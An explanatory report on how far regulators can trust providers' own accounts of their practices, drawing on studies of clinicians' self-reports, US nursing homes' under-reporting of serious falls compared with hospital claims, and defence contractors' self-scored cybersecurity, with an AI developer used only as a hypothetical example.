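# Provider self-reports as a baseline before independent verification

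## What a self-reported baseline is, and why answers differ from practice

A self-reported baseline is a first measurement of how organisations behave, based on what they say about themselves. Regulators, standards bodies and compilers of indexes use such baselines in fields including nursing care, defence contracting and artificial intelligence (AI), usually because they need information about an industry before they have the staff or legal powers to inspect it. Researchers have known for decades that people tend to give answers that make them look better than they are. It is harder to determine how large the distortion is and whether the baseline is still usable.

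Suppose a regulator's questionnaire asks an AI developer, "Do you test every system before release?" and the company ticks "yes". The regulator learns that the company knows outsiders expect testing, and that somebody there was willing to make the claim in writing, which may matter later if it turns out to be false. The regulator does not learn what the company counts as a test, whether "every system" includes minor updates or versions that only employees use, or whether a bad result has ever delayed a release. A company that runs a two-hour check the night before a launch and a company that spends two months testing can both truthfully tick "yes".

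The company in this example is the *provider*, meaning the organisation whose practices somebody wants to judge. A provider could also be a care home or a defence contractor. A provider's *self-report* is its own account of its practices or results, whether given on a form, in an interview or in a published document. A *baseline* is the first measurement in a series, against which people compare later checks or later years. A baseline doesn't have to be accurate, and people will judge progress by it even if it is thirty points too high.

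*Independent verification* is a check by someone other than the provider, using evidence the provider did not select. An outside inspector who reads only the three test reports the company chose to send does not meet this definition, because the company selected the evidence. An *audit* is a more formal check, a structured examination of records, systems or staff against a stated standard. The auditor is often a third-party assessor, an outside body that the provider may pay.

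The *reporting gap*, G = R − M, is the figure a provider reports (R) minus the figure an independent measure finds (M). If a provider reports that it tests 100% of its releases and an inspector finds adequate test records for 70%, the gap is 30 percentage points.

### From questionnaire to audit

A regulator that wants more than a ticked box usually works in steps, starting with a questionnaire or an interview for every provider. It then asks for documents, which in the example are the company's testing policy, a list of the year's releases and the test reports. Next, it sends inspectors to some of the providers, where they choose which releases to examine and talk to the engineers who ran the tests. A full audit comes last, if at all. Each step costs more per provider than the last, so it reaches fewer of them. The document review improves on the questionnaire or interview less than it seems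 to, because a provider that writes its own policy and selects its own reports is still largely describing itself.

Cost is the most obvious reason to start with a questionnaire. Medical researchers face the same choice when they study whether doctors follow clinical guidelines. *Awareness, agreement, adoption and adherence to type 2 diabetes mellitus guidelines*, a survey of Indonesian primary care doctors, describes self-reporting as the simplest and least expensive method. Indonesia has more than 70,000 general practitioners spread across an archipelago, so observing consultations nationwide would hardly have been practical. The researchers recruited their respondents at a conference in Jakarta instead.

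Checking also has drawbacks that have little to do with money. *Primary Care Physicians' Views on Screening and Management of Alcohol Abuse* (1999) says its researchers chose a questionnaire over an audit of patients' charts because audits are intrusive and may require patients' consent, and because doctors may not record that they asked about drinking, since they cannot bill for asking. An auditor who relied on the charts would miss some of these conversations. Other facts are not in any record. *Suitability of measures of self-reported medication adherence for routine clinical use* (Garfield, Clifford and colleagues, 2011) points out that patients' accounts can distinguish people who skip their medicine on purpose from people who forget it, two problems that need different remedies. Similarly, an inspector may be able to establish that an AI company skipped a test, but will probably have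 to ask the company why.

Once the answers are in, regulators put them to three uses, and the uses differ in how much error they can bear. To choose whom to inspect, a regulator needs only that low scores point towards weak providers. To compare provider A with provider B, it needs the two gaps to be about equal, because

R<sub>A</sub> − R<sub>B</sub> = (M<sub>A</sub> − M<sub>B</sub>) + (G<sub>A</sub> − G<sub>B</sub>).

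If two providers both exaggerate their scores by 20 points, the errors cancel out and a regulator can still compare them accurately. Errors also cancel when a regulator tracks one provider over time, if the provider exaggerates by the same amount each year. Suppose instead that a company's reported score rises from 80 to 95 while its measured score rises from 60 to 65. The regulator sees a 15-point improvement, but only 5 points are real. The other 10 come from a wider gap between the reported and measured scores. A regulator can therefore tolerate a large gap as long as it stays constant.

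### Where the errors come from

Suppose an inspector visits the AI company and finds that it released four of its ten systems that year without testing them. The company's "yes" was wrong. It may have lied, but several other explanations would also fit the evidence.

Psychologists use the term *social desirability bias* for the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. Paulhus (1984), in *Two-component models of socially desirable responding*, argued that it has two parts. The first is impression management, in which respondents know the truth but deliberately shade it for an audience. The second is self-deception, in which they honestly report a view of themselves that is too favourable. Paulhus later developed a questionnaire with separate items for each, and UBC Sauder's *Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding (BIDR)* gives a sample of both. One self-deception item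 is "I am a completely rational person", and a person who agrees with it may well believe it. An impression management item is "Once in a while I laugh at a dirty joke". Most people do, so someone who denies it is probably trying to look good.

Impression management and self-deception respond differently to pressure. When Paulhus compared scores under anonymous and public conditions, the scales most closely tied to impression management rose most in public. *Socially Desirable Responding and Sexuality Self-Reports* (Meston, Heiman and colleagues, 1998), which Paulhus co-wrote, likewise describes impression management as highly sensitive to circumstances such as a job interview, and self-deception as relatively resistant to them. If this carries over to regulation, deliberate distortion should increase when a licence or contract depends on the answer. A promise of confidentiality should reduce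 deliberate distortion but have little effect on self-deception.

The theory is about individuals, but it can apply to a company's answers because a person fills in the form. A company lawyer who knows about the four untested releases and ticks "yes" anyway is managing an impression. A chief executive who approved the testing policy two years ago and has since assumed that staff follow it is closer to self-deception.

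*Optimism bias* is the sincere overestimation of one's own performance or prospects. It overlaps with self-deception and distorts answers most when they depend on future plans. A company that intends to test everything starting next quarter may answer as though it already does.

The respondent may also have read the question differently from the official who wrote it. If the company thinks of its four untested releases as updates rather than systems, its "yes" is true as it understands the question. One remedy is to ask a narrower question. In Relias Media's *Pharmacy records reveal patient med adherence*, a researcher named Burman advises clinicians against asking patients whether they take their medicines correctly and recommends focused questions about the past three days. Similarly, an official could ask the AI company for the date of its latest release and the date it finished testing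 that release.

Sometimes the respondent does not know what happens in practice. In a large organisation, the form tends to go to someone in compliance or public policy, who may never have seen a test run and who answers from the written rules. This tends to raise the score even when the respondent is not trying to make the organisation look good, because written rules describe what ought to happen.

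Providers that never reply also make the baseline less certain. If 60 of 100 companies return the questionnaire and 54 of them say "yes", the regulator can truthfully report 90%. But the share of all 100 companies that would say "yes" could be anywhere from 54% to 94%, even before anyone checks whether the answers are true. The companies that don't reply may well be weaker. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) includes a small study of 23 American surgeons who were asked to rate themselves and whose teaching was rated by trainees. The trainees gave significantly higher marks to the surgeons who took part in the self-rating than to those who did not. *Quality of care of Egyptian asthmatic children*, a survey of clinicians with a response rate of 55–60%, raises a similar concern about its volunteers, because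 the researchers recruited them at medical education conferences, which may attract the more affluent and up-to-date practices.

Psychologists have tried for decades to write questions that expose deliberate distortion, which would be useful to a regulator, but the results are poor. Dodaj (2012), in *Social Desirability and Self-Reports*, had 200 students in Mostar complete a later version of Paulhus's questionnaire three times: once honestly, once as if applying to be a manager, and once as if applying to be a teacher. If Paulhus is right, the job should have affected scores on the scales for deliberate distortion but not on those for self-deception. Dodaj found some support for a difference in what people exaggerate (competence in some cases, virtue in others) but could not separate conscious from unconscious distortion.

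Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott (2021), in *Are social desirability scales desirable?*, tested the scales against behaviour by pooling 41 samples with 8,980 people who had filled in a social desirability scale and played economic games, in which a player can, for example, share money with a stranger or keep it. High scorers should have behaved less generously than other people if they were faking, and more generously if they were truly virtuous, but the correlation was close to zero. Paulhus Lab concedes in *Socially Desirable Responding* that the measures still mix up a respondent's style of answering with their real character. Paulhus's distinction therefore helps explain why an answer might be wrong, but a regulator has to look at the practice to find out whether a particular answer is wrong.

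### Why providers overstate good practices and omit bad events

The direction of the error depends on what the question is about. According to Dodaj's summary, Paulhus's later work separates promoting one's good qualities from denying one's bad ones, and each can be sincere or deliberate. UBC Psychology's *The Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding* describes sincere denial as a repudiation of negative characteristics. Meston and colleagues note that people answering surveys overreport some acts, deny others, and leave blank the questions they think will reflect badly on them. Blanks are a particular problem on an incident form, where an official may read an empty box as "no incidents".

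Memory errors add to the imbalance. Adams, Soumerai and colleagues (1999), in *Evidence of self-report bias in assessing adherence to guidelines*, mention that people forget events, which lowers the count, and also "telescope" them, remembering them as more recent than they were, so that a test from fourteen months ago is counted in an answer about the past year. Forgetting may offset some of the over-reporting of good practices that comes from wanting to look good, but it adds to the under-reporting of bad events.

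Organisations' answers can also differ from practice because a good practice normally exists as a written rule, and a respondent can cite the rule without knowing of any case where staff broke it. A bad event gets reported only if somebody noticed it, recognised it as an incident and wrote it down. A provider with weak monitoring will therefore sincerely report few incidents, and the regulator cannot tell from the number alone whether the provider is safe or inattentive.

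### Two reviews of clinicians

Medicine offers some of the best evidence on the size of the gap, because clinicians leave records and researchers can send them actors posing as patients. Adams and colleagues searched MEDLINE, a large index of medical research, and found 326 studies from 1980 to 1996 of whether clinicians followed practice guidelines. In 1980, 18% of such studies used self-reports; by 1995, 41% relied on them exclusively. Only 20 of the 326 used both self-reports and an objective measure, and Adams and colleagues could match the two in ten of those. These ten studies yielded 37 comparisons between the proportion of eligible patients to whom clinicians said they gave a service and the proportion shown in charts, billing data or prescriptions, or in notes by observers and the actors.

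The clinicians overstated their adherence in 32 of the 37 comparisons (87%). The median overstatement was 27 percentage points. With a gap of that size, a doctor who reports offering a screening test to 80% of eligible patients actually offers it to 53%.

Three of the five exceptions came from a single study of the prevention of sexually transmitted disease and concerned especially sensitive topics. The other two came from a study in Pakistan of the treatment of childhood diarrhoea, whose researchers believed that the general practitioners did not know the guidelines. Doctors who do not know the guidelines cannot shift their answers towards them. Adams and colleagues suggest that the spread of guidelines itself creates pressure to claim compliance, but they call for research to test the link because two comparisons are very little evidence. If they are right, a regulator that publishes a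 standard and repeats its questionnaire a year later may record progress that is partly providers learning what to say. This risk matters because the median overstatement was larger than the real improvement that followed many programmes to get clinicians to adopt guidelines.

Incomplete records could explain some of the gap, because doctors sometimes examine patients without noting it, and the chart then understates their care. Adams and colleagues accept this but doubt that it accounts for so large and consistent a difference across such varied measures. They seem right, because assessments by actors posing as patients do not depend on the doctor's notes. A better objection is that ten studies are few, and that the review treats face-to-face interviews and paper questionnaires as equally prone to bias when they may not be. Adams and colleagues do allow self-reports one use, as evidence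 of whether clinicians know what the guidelines recommend. Similarly, the regulator could safely infer little more from the AI company's "yes" than that the company knows what it is expected to do.

Davis and colleagues asked instead whether doctors who rate themselves highly are better doctors. They screened 725 articles published up to July 2006 and kept 17 studies from Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. These studies compared the self-ratings of doctors or similar clinicians with an outside measure, such as an examination, a simulated procedure or a supervisor's rating. Of the 20 comparisons they made, 13 found little, no or an inverse relation between the self-rating and the outside measure, and seven found a positive one.

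In one of the inverse results, 93 American clinicians rated their confidence at injecting a knee joint, then injected a model knee while observers scored them. The more confident clinicians did somewhat worse (a correlation of −0.25, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking and 0 is none). The count of seven positive results is also generous, because it includes a Canadian study of 55 doctors in which those who thought themselves most sensitive to patients' hidden emotions were less accurate at diagnosing distress.

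In several of the studies, the least skilled doctors and the most confident ones judged themselves least accurately. This matters to a regulator deciding whom to inspect, because providers like them would not appear at the bottom of a self-reported ranking, where an inspector would look first. A detailed checklist may not solve the problem. In a study of 12 American trainees who assessed a patient for dementia, the trainees and the expert observers agreed on six of seven broad ratings but on none of 17 specific items. The sample is too small to prove much, but narrow questions are apparently not always more reliable.

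Davis and colleagues call the quality of the evidence suboptimal, and they did not pool the results because the studies measured different skills in different ways. A regulator also cannot use their review to estimate how much doctors overstate their performance, since self-ratings can track performance closely and still all be too high. *The Validity and Reliability of Self-Reported Adherence to Using Offloading Treatment* examines both correlation and overstatement, though in patients rather than providers. People with diabetic foot ulcers reported how faithfully they wore a removable device that takes pressure off the wound, and the researchers compared the reports with objective measurements. The correlation was 0.46, so patients who reported wearing the device more tended to wear it more, but the reports were on average 43 percentage points too high.

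The size of the error varies by topic and by respondent. *Medication nonadherence* describes an American study of people taking drugs to prevent HIV infection, in which urine tests contradicted 12–15% of those who claimed full adherence. Among the foot-ulcer patients, about 95% of the individual differences should fall between roughly 4 and 90 points, so subtracting 43 from everyone's answer would have left many of them badly wrong. A regulator that checks a random sample of providers can estimate the average gap and correct the industry-wide figure, but it still won't know which of the unchecked providers have the largest gaps.

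## US nursing homes: reported falls compared with hospital claims

Researchers can check how nearly all US nursing homes report serious falls, rather than only a sample of homes. When a resident falls and breaks a hip, the nursing home has to report the fall to the government. The hospital that treats the resident separately bills Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger disabled people. The bill, or claim, includes codes for the injury and its cause, so researchers can look up whether the nursing home reported the same fall.

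### How a fall becomes a published rate

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, requires nursing homes to assess every resident using a standard form, the Minimum Data Set (MDS). The home's own staff complete it when a resident arrives, every 90 days after that, after any significant change in the resident's condition, and when the resident leaves. A hospital admission counts as leaving, so the home must complete a discharge assessment within 14 days and submit it within another 14. Staff record whether the resident has fallen since the last assessment and, if so, how many falls caused no injury, a minor injury or a major one. In the years researchers have studied, a major injury meant a broken bone, a dislocated joint, a closed head injury with altered consciousness, or a subdural haematoma (bleeding between the brain and the skull).

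CMS uses these answers to calculate the percentage of a home's long-stay residents (those who have lived there for more than 100 days) who had at least one fall with major injury. It publishes the figure on Care Compare, a website that helps families choose a home. The figure counts towards the home's overall rating of one to five stars, along with inspection results, staffing and other quality measures. Care Compare now also shows a fall rate for stays that Medicare pays for, which are generally shorter, but that rate does not affect the stars.

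The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), which audits federal health programmes, notes in *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) that homes may have a disincentive to report falls. Suppose 4 of a home's 100 long-stay residents have a serious fall in a year. Its published rate should be 4%, which is worse than the national average of 3.4% for the year to June 2023. If staff report only two of the falls, the published rate is 2% and the home looks safer than average. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) will also use the rate to help set Medicare payments from 2027.

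Omissions often go unnoticed because state inspectors visit about once a year and check the assessments of only a sample of residents. In its reply to HHS OIG, CMS said that most homes would face consequences for not reporting, such as a financial penalty. It also acknowledged that some homes may fill in the forms in ways that keep bad events out of the quality measures.

### The first national comparison

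Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry (2020), in *Assessment of nursing home reporting of major injury falls for quality measurement*, started with the hospital admissions of all Medicare beneficiaries between January 2011 and September 2015. They kept the admissions that hospitals had coded as accidental falls with one of the major injuries on the MDS list. They then looked for a nursing home discharge assessment dated no more than a day before the admission, and required the patient to have returned to the same home within a day of leaving hospital. The return requirement excluded many genuine falls, but in the remaining cases the home had the injured resident back in its care and so almost certainly knew about the fall.

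Hospital claims showed 150,828 falls that nursing homes should have reported as major injuries, and the homes had reported 57.5% of them. They reported 62.9% of the falls among long-stay residents and 47.2% among short-stay residents. They also reported 59.0% of the falls among white residents but only 46.4% among other residents, so using the MDS to study racial differences in falls would give distorted results.

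Sanghavi and colleagues also used the claims to calculate each home's fall rate in 2014 and found a correlation of 0.22 with the rate on the government website. The fifth of homes with the highest claims-based rates averaged 6.0 falls per 100 residents, compared with 1.1 in the fifth with the lowest. The website's averages for the same two groups were 4.1% and 2.7%, a ratio of about 1.5 rather than more than 5. Families would also have had trouble telling the groups apart by their quality star ratings, because at least 75% of the homes in every fifth had four or five stars.

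Some of this mismatch is probably chance. A 100-resident home in the middle fifth had only two or three such falls in the year, and a count that small varies a lot from year to year. The two rates also cover somewhat different residents and falls. The correlation would therefore have been well below 1 even if every home had reported every fall.

### Low reporting and high ratings

*Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*, a 2023 paper by Sanghavi and Zihan Chen, extended the data to 2017 and added pressure ulcers, wounds that develop when a person lies or sits in one position for too long. Sanghavi and Chen counted only ulcers at stages 3 and 4, where the wound goes through the full thickness of the skin. The 13,179 homes studied had reported 60.0% of 98,669 hospital stays for falls among long-stay residents and 67.7% of 39,894 hospital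 stays for severe ulcers.

Individual homes varied widely around these averages. About 31% reported fewer than half of their falls, and about 30% reported more than four-fifths. The table compares these two groups, and the equivalent groups for ulcers.

| Long-stay residents | Falls: low-reporting homes | Falls: high-reporting homes | Ulcers: low-reporting homes | Ulcers: high-reporting homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
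| Share of hospital-recorded events reported | 33.0% | 94.3% | 34.2% | 94.5% |
| Hospital stays per 100 residents | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Published rate | 2.6% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 8.2% |
| Average quality stars | 3.69 | 3.52 | 3.57 | 3.41 |
| Average overall stars | 3.08 | 3.22 | 2.90 | 2.77 |

The effect of reporting is clearer for falls than for ulcers. Residents of the two groups of homes went to hospital after falls at nearly the same rate, but the published fall rate was about 40% higher in the homes that reported more completely. Those homes did send more residents to hospital for ulcers, so their worse published ulcer figures partly reflect a real difference.

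Low-reporting homes gained only a small advantage in their quality ratings, less than a fifth of a star. For falls, their overall ratings were slightly lower than those of other homes because they did worse on inspections and staffing. The overall rating would therefore have misled families less than the reported fall rate.

Sanghavi and Chen found that states whose homes reported 10 percentage points more of their ulcers tended to report about 4 points fewer of their falls. Their explanation is that homes report more accurately the events they see more often. White residents have more serious falls, Black residents have more severe ulcers, and US nursing homes are racially segregated, so different homes get practice at recording different events. A regulator would therefore have to check each measure separately, rather than use a home's reporting of falls to judge how far to trust its other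 figures.

### The Inspector General's report of 2025

HHS OIG repeated the comparison for falls between July 2022 and June 2023. Like Sanghavi and colleagues, it began with hospital claims coded for a fall and a major injury, but it also included patients in Medicare Advantage, the version of Medicare that private insurers run. It counted a patient as a nursing home resident if a home had filed a discharge assessment dated within one day of the start of the hospital stay, and it did not require the patient to return to the home. It then checked whether the assessment recorded at least one fall with major injury. Homes did not report 18,369 of 42,236 falls, or 43%.

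This is almost exactly the share that Sanghavi and colleagues found for 2011–2015 (42.5%), but reporting for long-stay residents may well have improved. Homes failed to report 27% of long-stay residents' falls in the later study, compared with 37% in the earlier one. For short-stay residents, the shares were 54% and 53%, respectively. The overall shares are hard to compare because the two samples contain different mixes of residents. About a third of the falls in the earlier study involved short-stay residents, whereas 61% of the residents in HHS OIG's study were short-stay. The two teams also defined a short stay differently, so the comparison by length of stay is rough.

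Reporting varied widely by state. Homes in Washington, DC, left out 64% of falls, and those in California and Nevada left out about 60%, while homes in South Dakota left out 21%. HHS OIG suggests that some states' training or inspections may do more to encourage accurate reporting. Reporting varied less by type of owner. For-profit homes left out 45% of falls, nonprofit homes 39% and government-owned homes 33%. Homes in chains left out 45%, compared with 41% for independent homes, and rural homes left out 31%, compared with 48% for other homes.

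Homes with the lowest published fall rates (0–2%) had failed to report almost two-thirds of the falls that HHS OIG found, compared with about one-third for homes with the highest published rates (5% or more). One large nonprofit home in New York reported 3 of its 13 serious falls and had a published rate of 1.3% and a five-star rating.

HHS OIG concludes that low published rates are likely due to failures to report, not to residents falling less often. Its figures do not fully establish this. A home that leaves out falls will almost by definition have a lower published rate, so some link between unreported falls and low rates was bound to appear, and some homes with low rates may also be safer than average. HHS OIG could not calculate what the published rates should have been, because they also include falls outside its study. The best support for its conclusion comes from Sanghavi and Chen,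 whose low-reporting homes had far lower published fall rates but almost the same rate of hospital stays. Families could learn almost nothing about reporting from the overall star rating, since five-star homes left out 45% of falls and one-star homes 43%.

### How uneven reporting reverses a ranking

Suppose two homes have 100 long-stay residents each. In home A, 10 residents have a serious fall during the year, and the home reports 4 of the falls. In home B, 6 residents have a serious fall, and the home reports all 6. Care Compare shows 4% for home A and 6% for home B, so a family comparing these figures would choose home A, the more dangerous home.

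In the notation of the previous section, the reporting gap is −6 for home A and 0 for home B. The difference between the published figures is

R<sub>A</sub> − R<sub>B</sub> = (10 − 6) + (−6 − 0) = −2.

Home A has 4 more falls than the other home, but it leaves so many more unreported that it appears to have 2 fewer. The ranking would have been correct if both homes had left the same number of falls unreported, or had reported the same proportion of them.

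| What the homes report | Home A publishes | Home B publishes | Home that looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every fall | 10% | 6% | B |
| All but 2 falls each | 8% | 4% | B |
| Half of their falls | 5% | 3% | B |
| A reports 4 of 10, B reports 6 of 6 | 4% | 6% | A |

If home A has 10 falls and home B has 6, home A looks safer whenever the share of falls it reports is less than 60% of the share home B reports. Differences of that size are common. The low-reporting homes in Sanghavi and Chen's study reported 33.0% of their falls on average, and the high-reporting ones reported 94.3%. At those rates, a low-reporting home could have more than two and a half times as many falls as a high-reporting one and still report fewer.

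A regulator that used the published rates to choose which homes to inspect would make the same mistake as the family. It would inspect home B, and the staff there would learn that reporting every fall leads to inspections.

### What hospital claims leave out

Hospital claims are billing records and have gaps of their own. These studies leave out falls treated only in the emergency department or in the nursing home. Homes must report those falls too, but the 57% reporting rate may not apply to them. Some claims also lack the codes that identify a fall, although Sanghavi and colleagues estimate that about 90% of injury cases in their study period had a coded cause. HHS OIG warns that Medicare Advantage records are often less complete than ordinary claims.

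Missing claims make the count of falls too low, but they distort the share that homes reported only if hospitals are more likely to miscode the falls that homes leave out. Sanghavi and colleagues think this unlikely because hospitals and nursing homes have separate paperwork and incentives. Counting a fall that happened elsewhere against a home is a bigger worry. For example, if a short-stay resident went home on Monday and fell there on Tuesday, HHS OIG's matching rule could count it as a nursing home fall. This probably did not affect the result much, since Sanghavi and colleagues found nearly the same share of unreported short-stay falls under a rule that excluded such cases.

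HHS OIG did not try to determine why homes left falls out, and some of the reasons may be innocent. Staff who send a resident to hospital may not know that her hip is broken. CMS expects the home to correct the form when it finds out, but a busy home may not do so. Weighted by the size of each group of residents, Sanghavi and colleagues' figures imply that homes recorded a fall of some kind in about 77% of cases and a major injury in 57.5%. In a little under half of the omissions, staff had recorded a fall but not its severity, either because they did not know it or because they played it down. In the rest they had recorded no fall at all, which confusion about the severity of the injury cannot explain.

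Homes were much better at reporting falls that happened before a resident arrived. The MDS also asks whether a new resident fell in the month before admission, and homes reported 94.3% of those falls, even though they had to learn about them from families and medical records. Sanghavi and colleagues suggest that homes may under-report falls when others might hold them responsible, or that they may have better procedures for admissions than for discharges.

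Other evidence fits poorly with deliberate concealment. Homes reported only 33–44% of falls from two to six months before a resident's arrival, depending on the group of residents, though they had no more reason to hide these than recent ones. They were also worst at reporting falls among short-stay residents, even in 2011–2015, when the government website had no short-stay fall measure and omitting a fall would have gained them little. Poor record-keeping probably explains a good part of the gap. The incentive to look good may matter most by discouraging homes from looking for missing falls, since each one they find will worsen their rating.

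### Adding administrative records

HHS OIG recommended that CMS make the MDS data on falls more complete and accurate, and that it explore whether the same methods could improve other quality measures. CMS agreed to both. It pointed to a new validation programme, in which auditors will compare some homes' assessments with their medical records, and said that inspectors who find a pattern of knowingly false entries should refer it for investigation. The audits should find falls that staff recorded in a resident's notes but left off the assessment. They are less likely to find falls that staff never wrote down, because the home also keeps the medical records.

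CMS is also changing the fall measure itself. Its plan, which a research contractor set out in RTI International's *Long-Stay Nursing Home* (2025), has three steps:

1. Count every resident for whom the home reported a fall with major injury, as now.
2. Add residents for whom the home reported a fall but no major injury, if a claim from around that time shows one.
3. Add residents for whom the home reported no fall, if a claim has codes for both a fall and a major injury.

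The third step matters most for a home that reports nothing. A panel of 12 experts advising CMS had split evenly over whether to include it. The new measure will also use emergency department visits and claims to Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, so it will include some falls that the earlier studies could not detect. It will still miss injuries billed only to private insurers.

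CMS released the specification in November 2025 but did not set a date for publishing the new rates, according to its *Quality Measures* page. LeadingAge Minnesota, an association of care providers, notes that the star ratings still use the old measure and that CMS has not announced when they will change. HHS OIG's page for the report lists both recommendations as unimplemented, with an update expected in January 2027. CMS has moved faster with home health agencies, where HHS OIG found in 2023 that more than half of serious falls went unreported. The fall measure for these agencies has included claims since January 2026, according to Home Health Line, a trade publication.

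After the switch, published rates will probably rise even if residents fall no more often, because the new measure counts more kinds of injury and detects more falls. CMS also changed the definitions of "fall" and "major injury" on the form in October 2025, as AAPACN, a post-acute care nursing association, explains. A home's rates from before and after these changes will not be directly comparable, which will make the old baseline harder to use.

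For staffing, CMS has already replaced homes' own summaries with payroll records. Sanghavi and colleagues describe the payroll figures as likely more reliable, and cite research by Geng and colleagues that compared the two sources and found discrepancies and evidence of manipulation around inspectors' visits. A home can exaggerate its staffing on a form by writing down a different number, but payroll records also have to match what it pays its staff. That is a good reason to expect an improvement, but it does not show how large the improvement was or whether the new figures are accurate. Homes still submit the payroll data themselves, and HHS OIG was still auditing the reported hours when it published its report on falls in September 2025.

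## US defence contractors: self-scored cybersecurity and the suspended move to outside assessment

US defence contractors score their own cybersecurity. They report good practices, unlike nursing homes, which report bad events and look better when they leave some out. At least two contractors have given themselves nearly perfect scores when outsiders put them in the bottom fifth of the scale. A false score can lead to a federal fraud case, so contractors have a strong reason to answer carefully.

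The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, relies on about 200,000 private companies, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal programmes for Congress.) Many of these companies hold "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret, such as technical drawings. Since 2016 the department has required them to protect it by meeting the 110 security requirements in Special Publication (SP) 800-171, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The requirements cover matters such as who can log in, how a company monitors its systems and what it does after a break-in.

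### How a contractor scores itself

In November 2020 a new rule made contractors sum up their compliance in a single score and post it in a government database, the Supplier Performance Risk System. A contractor starts with 110 points and subtracts some for each requirement it has not met. Critical requirements cost 5 points each, as ITGS, a consultancy, explains, and the others cost 3 or 1. If a company fails *a* requirements worth 5 points, *b* worth 3 and *c* worth 1, its score is

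S = 110 − 5a − 3b − c.

Suppose a small machine shop works through the list and finds 13 unmet requirements: four worth 5 points, three worth 3 and six worth 1. Its score is 110 − 20 − 9 − 6 = 75. A company that met none of the requirements would score −203. A company could meet 88 of the 110 requirements and still score zero if the 22 it failed were worth 5 points each, so the score should not be read as a percentage.

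The Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC, 2020), whose government assessors check contractors, says the scoring method is not designed to credit partial implementation, with minor exceptions. If the machine shop installs security updates on 90 of its 100 computers, it should normally subtract as many points as if it had updated none. A well-meaning company can easily get this wrong, and if it counts ten half-met 5-point requirements as met, its score will be 50 points too high.

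The contractor's own score is only a "basic" assessment. In a "medium" assessment, DIBCAC's staff review documents and discuss them with the company, and in a "high" one they also observe the company to confirm that its security measures work. Contracting officers needed neither of these to award a contract, and a self-score was enough even if it was inaccurate. According to the Aerospace Corporation's *Supplier Performance Risk System* (2021), the rules required them to verify that a bidder had an assessment on record.

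### The MORSECORP case

MORSECORP, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with Army and Air Force contracts, filed a score of 104 in January 2021, which implies that it fell short on at most six requirements. In July 2022 an outside cybersecurity consultant told the company that its score was −142. No requirement is worth more than 5 points, so a company that loses 252 points must have failed at least 51 of the 110. The two scores differ by 246 points on a scale 313 points long.

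The company left the score of 104 in the database for another eleven months. In March 2023 the government served it with a subpoena about its cybersecurity, and in June it updated the score. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case.

MORSECORP admitted this sequence of events, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. It also admitted that it had not fully met the NIST requirements between January 2018 and February 2023, had no consolidated written security plan for each of its systems until January 2021, and had used an outside email host without ensuring that the host met federal security standards. It did not admit fraud. The government alleged that MORSECORP knew it was breaking the security terms of its contracts when it asked for payment, and the settlement resolved that allegation without a trial.

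The admitted facts therefore leave open why the company filed a score of 104. Whoever prepared the score may have known it was false, or may equally have answered from written policies or counted half-finished work as complete. Ignorance cannot explain why the company left the score in place after July 2022, because by then the consultant had given it the lower figure. The company may have hoped to fix the problems before filing a new score, but any official who checked in the meantime would still have seen 104.

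### How a false score becomes a fraud case

The False Claims Act lets the government recover money from companies that knowingly submit false claims for payment. A contractor's invoice can count as a false claim if the contractor knows it has not met the contract's security terms, and an inflated score helps show what it told the government. The Act treats reckless disregard of the truth as knowledge, so a company cannot protect itself by deliberately not checking whether it complies.

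The Act also lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of whatever it recovers. A whistleblower brought the suit against MORSECORP and received $851,000, or 18.5% of the settlement. The Justice Department does not give the whistleblower's job, but DTC Today's *Your SPRS Score Is a First Impression* describes the person as a company insider. An insider can see evidence that the company did not choose to show outsiders, so a whistleblower can serve as a kind of unofficial inspector. But the government cannot count on having one at every company.

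In the second case, the government's own assessors found the problem. LOGZONE, a logistics company in Huntsville, Alabama, gave itself a perfect 110 in October 2021 while working for the Navy. DIBCAC assessed it in February 2024 and scored it at −170, according to Arnold & Porter's *Not So Perfect* (2026). By the same arithmetic, the company must have failed at least 56 requirements. Its security could have deteriorated in the more than two years between the scores, but that seems unlikely to explain a 280-point drop.

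LOGZONE agreed in June 2026 to pay $507,144. The claims are allegations only, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*. DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026) reports that the company did not admit liability. Neither the settlement nor the press release mentions a whistleblower. The law firm Arnold & Porter infers that the difference between the two scores probably prompted the investigation.

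LOGZONE's total payment was twice the restitution it owed. A company that loses at trial typically pays triple damages. Suppose a contractor gains as much from a false score as the government loses. If it expects to pay double when caught, lying is unprofitable only if the chance of getting caught is above one in two. At triple damages, the threshold falls to one in three. Legal fees and a damaged reputation lower both thresholds, but deterrence still depends on someone checking the score or coming forward.

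### What is known about other contractors

Both companies came to public attention because someone found a very large gap, so they are unlikely to be typical. The department has apparently never published a comparison of self-scores with assessed scores across many contractors.

The nearest substitute is a 2019 audit by the DoD Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog. From 12,075 contractors with contracts worth $1 million or more, the office selected 26 and assessed the security of nine. According to GAO's summary, companies did not consistently implement the requirements. The sample was nonstatistical, so it does not support an estimate of how many of the 12,075 had the same problems. The audit also predates the 2020 scoring rule, so it cannot show how accurately contractors score themselves.

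Surveys are a larger but weaker source of evidence. CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, commissioned a 2026 survey of 302 contractors, and MeriTalk reports that their average score was 51, up from 33 the year before. Contractors therefore lost an average of 59 points, which means they failed to meet at least 12 of the 110 requirements in their contracts on average. Many contractors are evidently willing to report that they fall short, and if they mostly overrate themselves, as doctors did, the true average is even lower. The self-scores are therefore useful as a minimum estimate of the problem.

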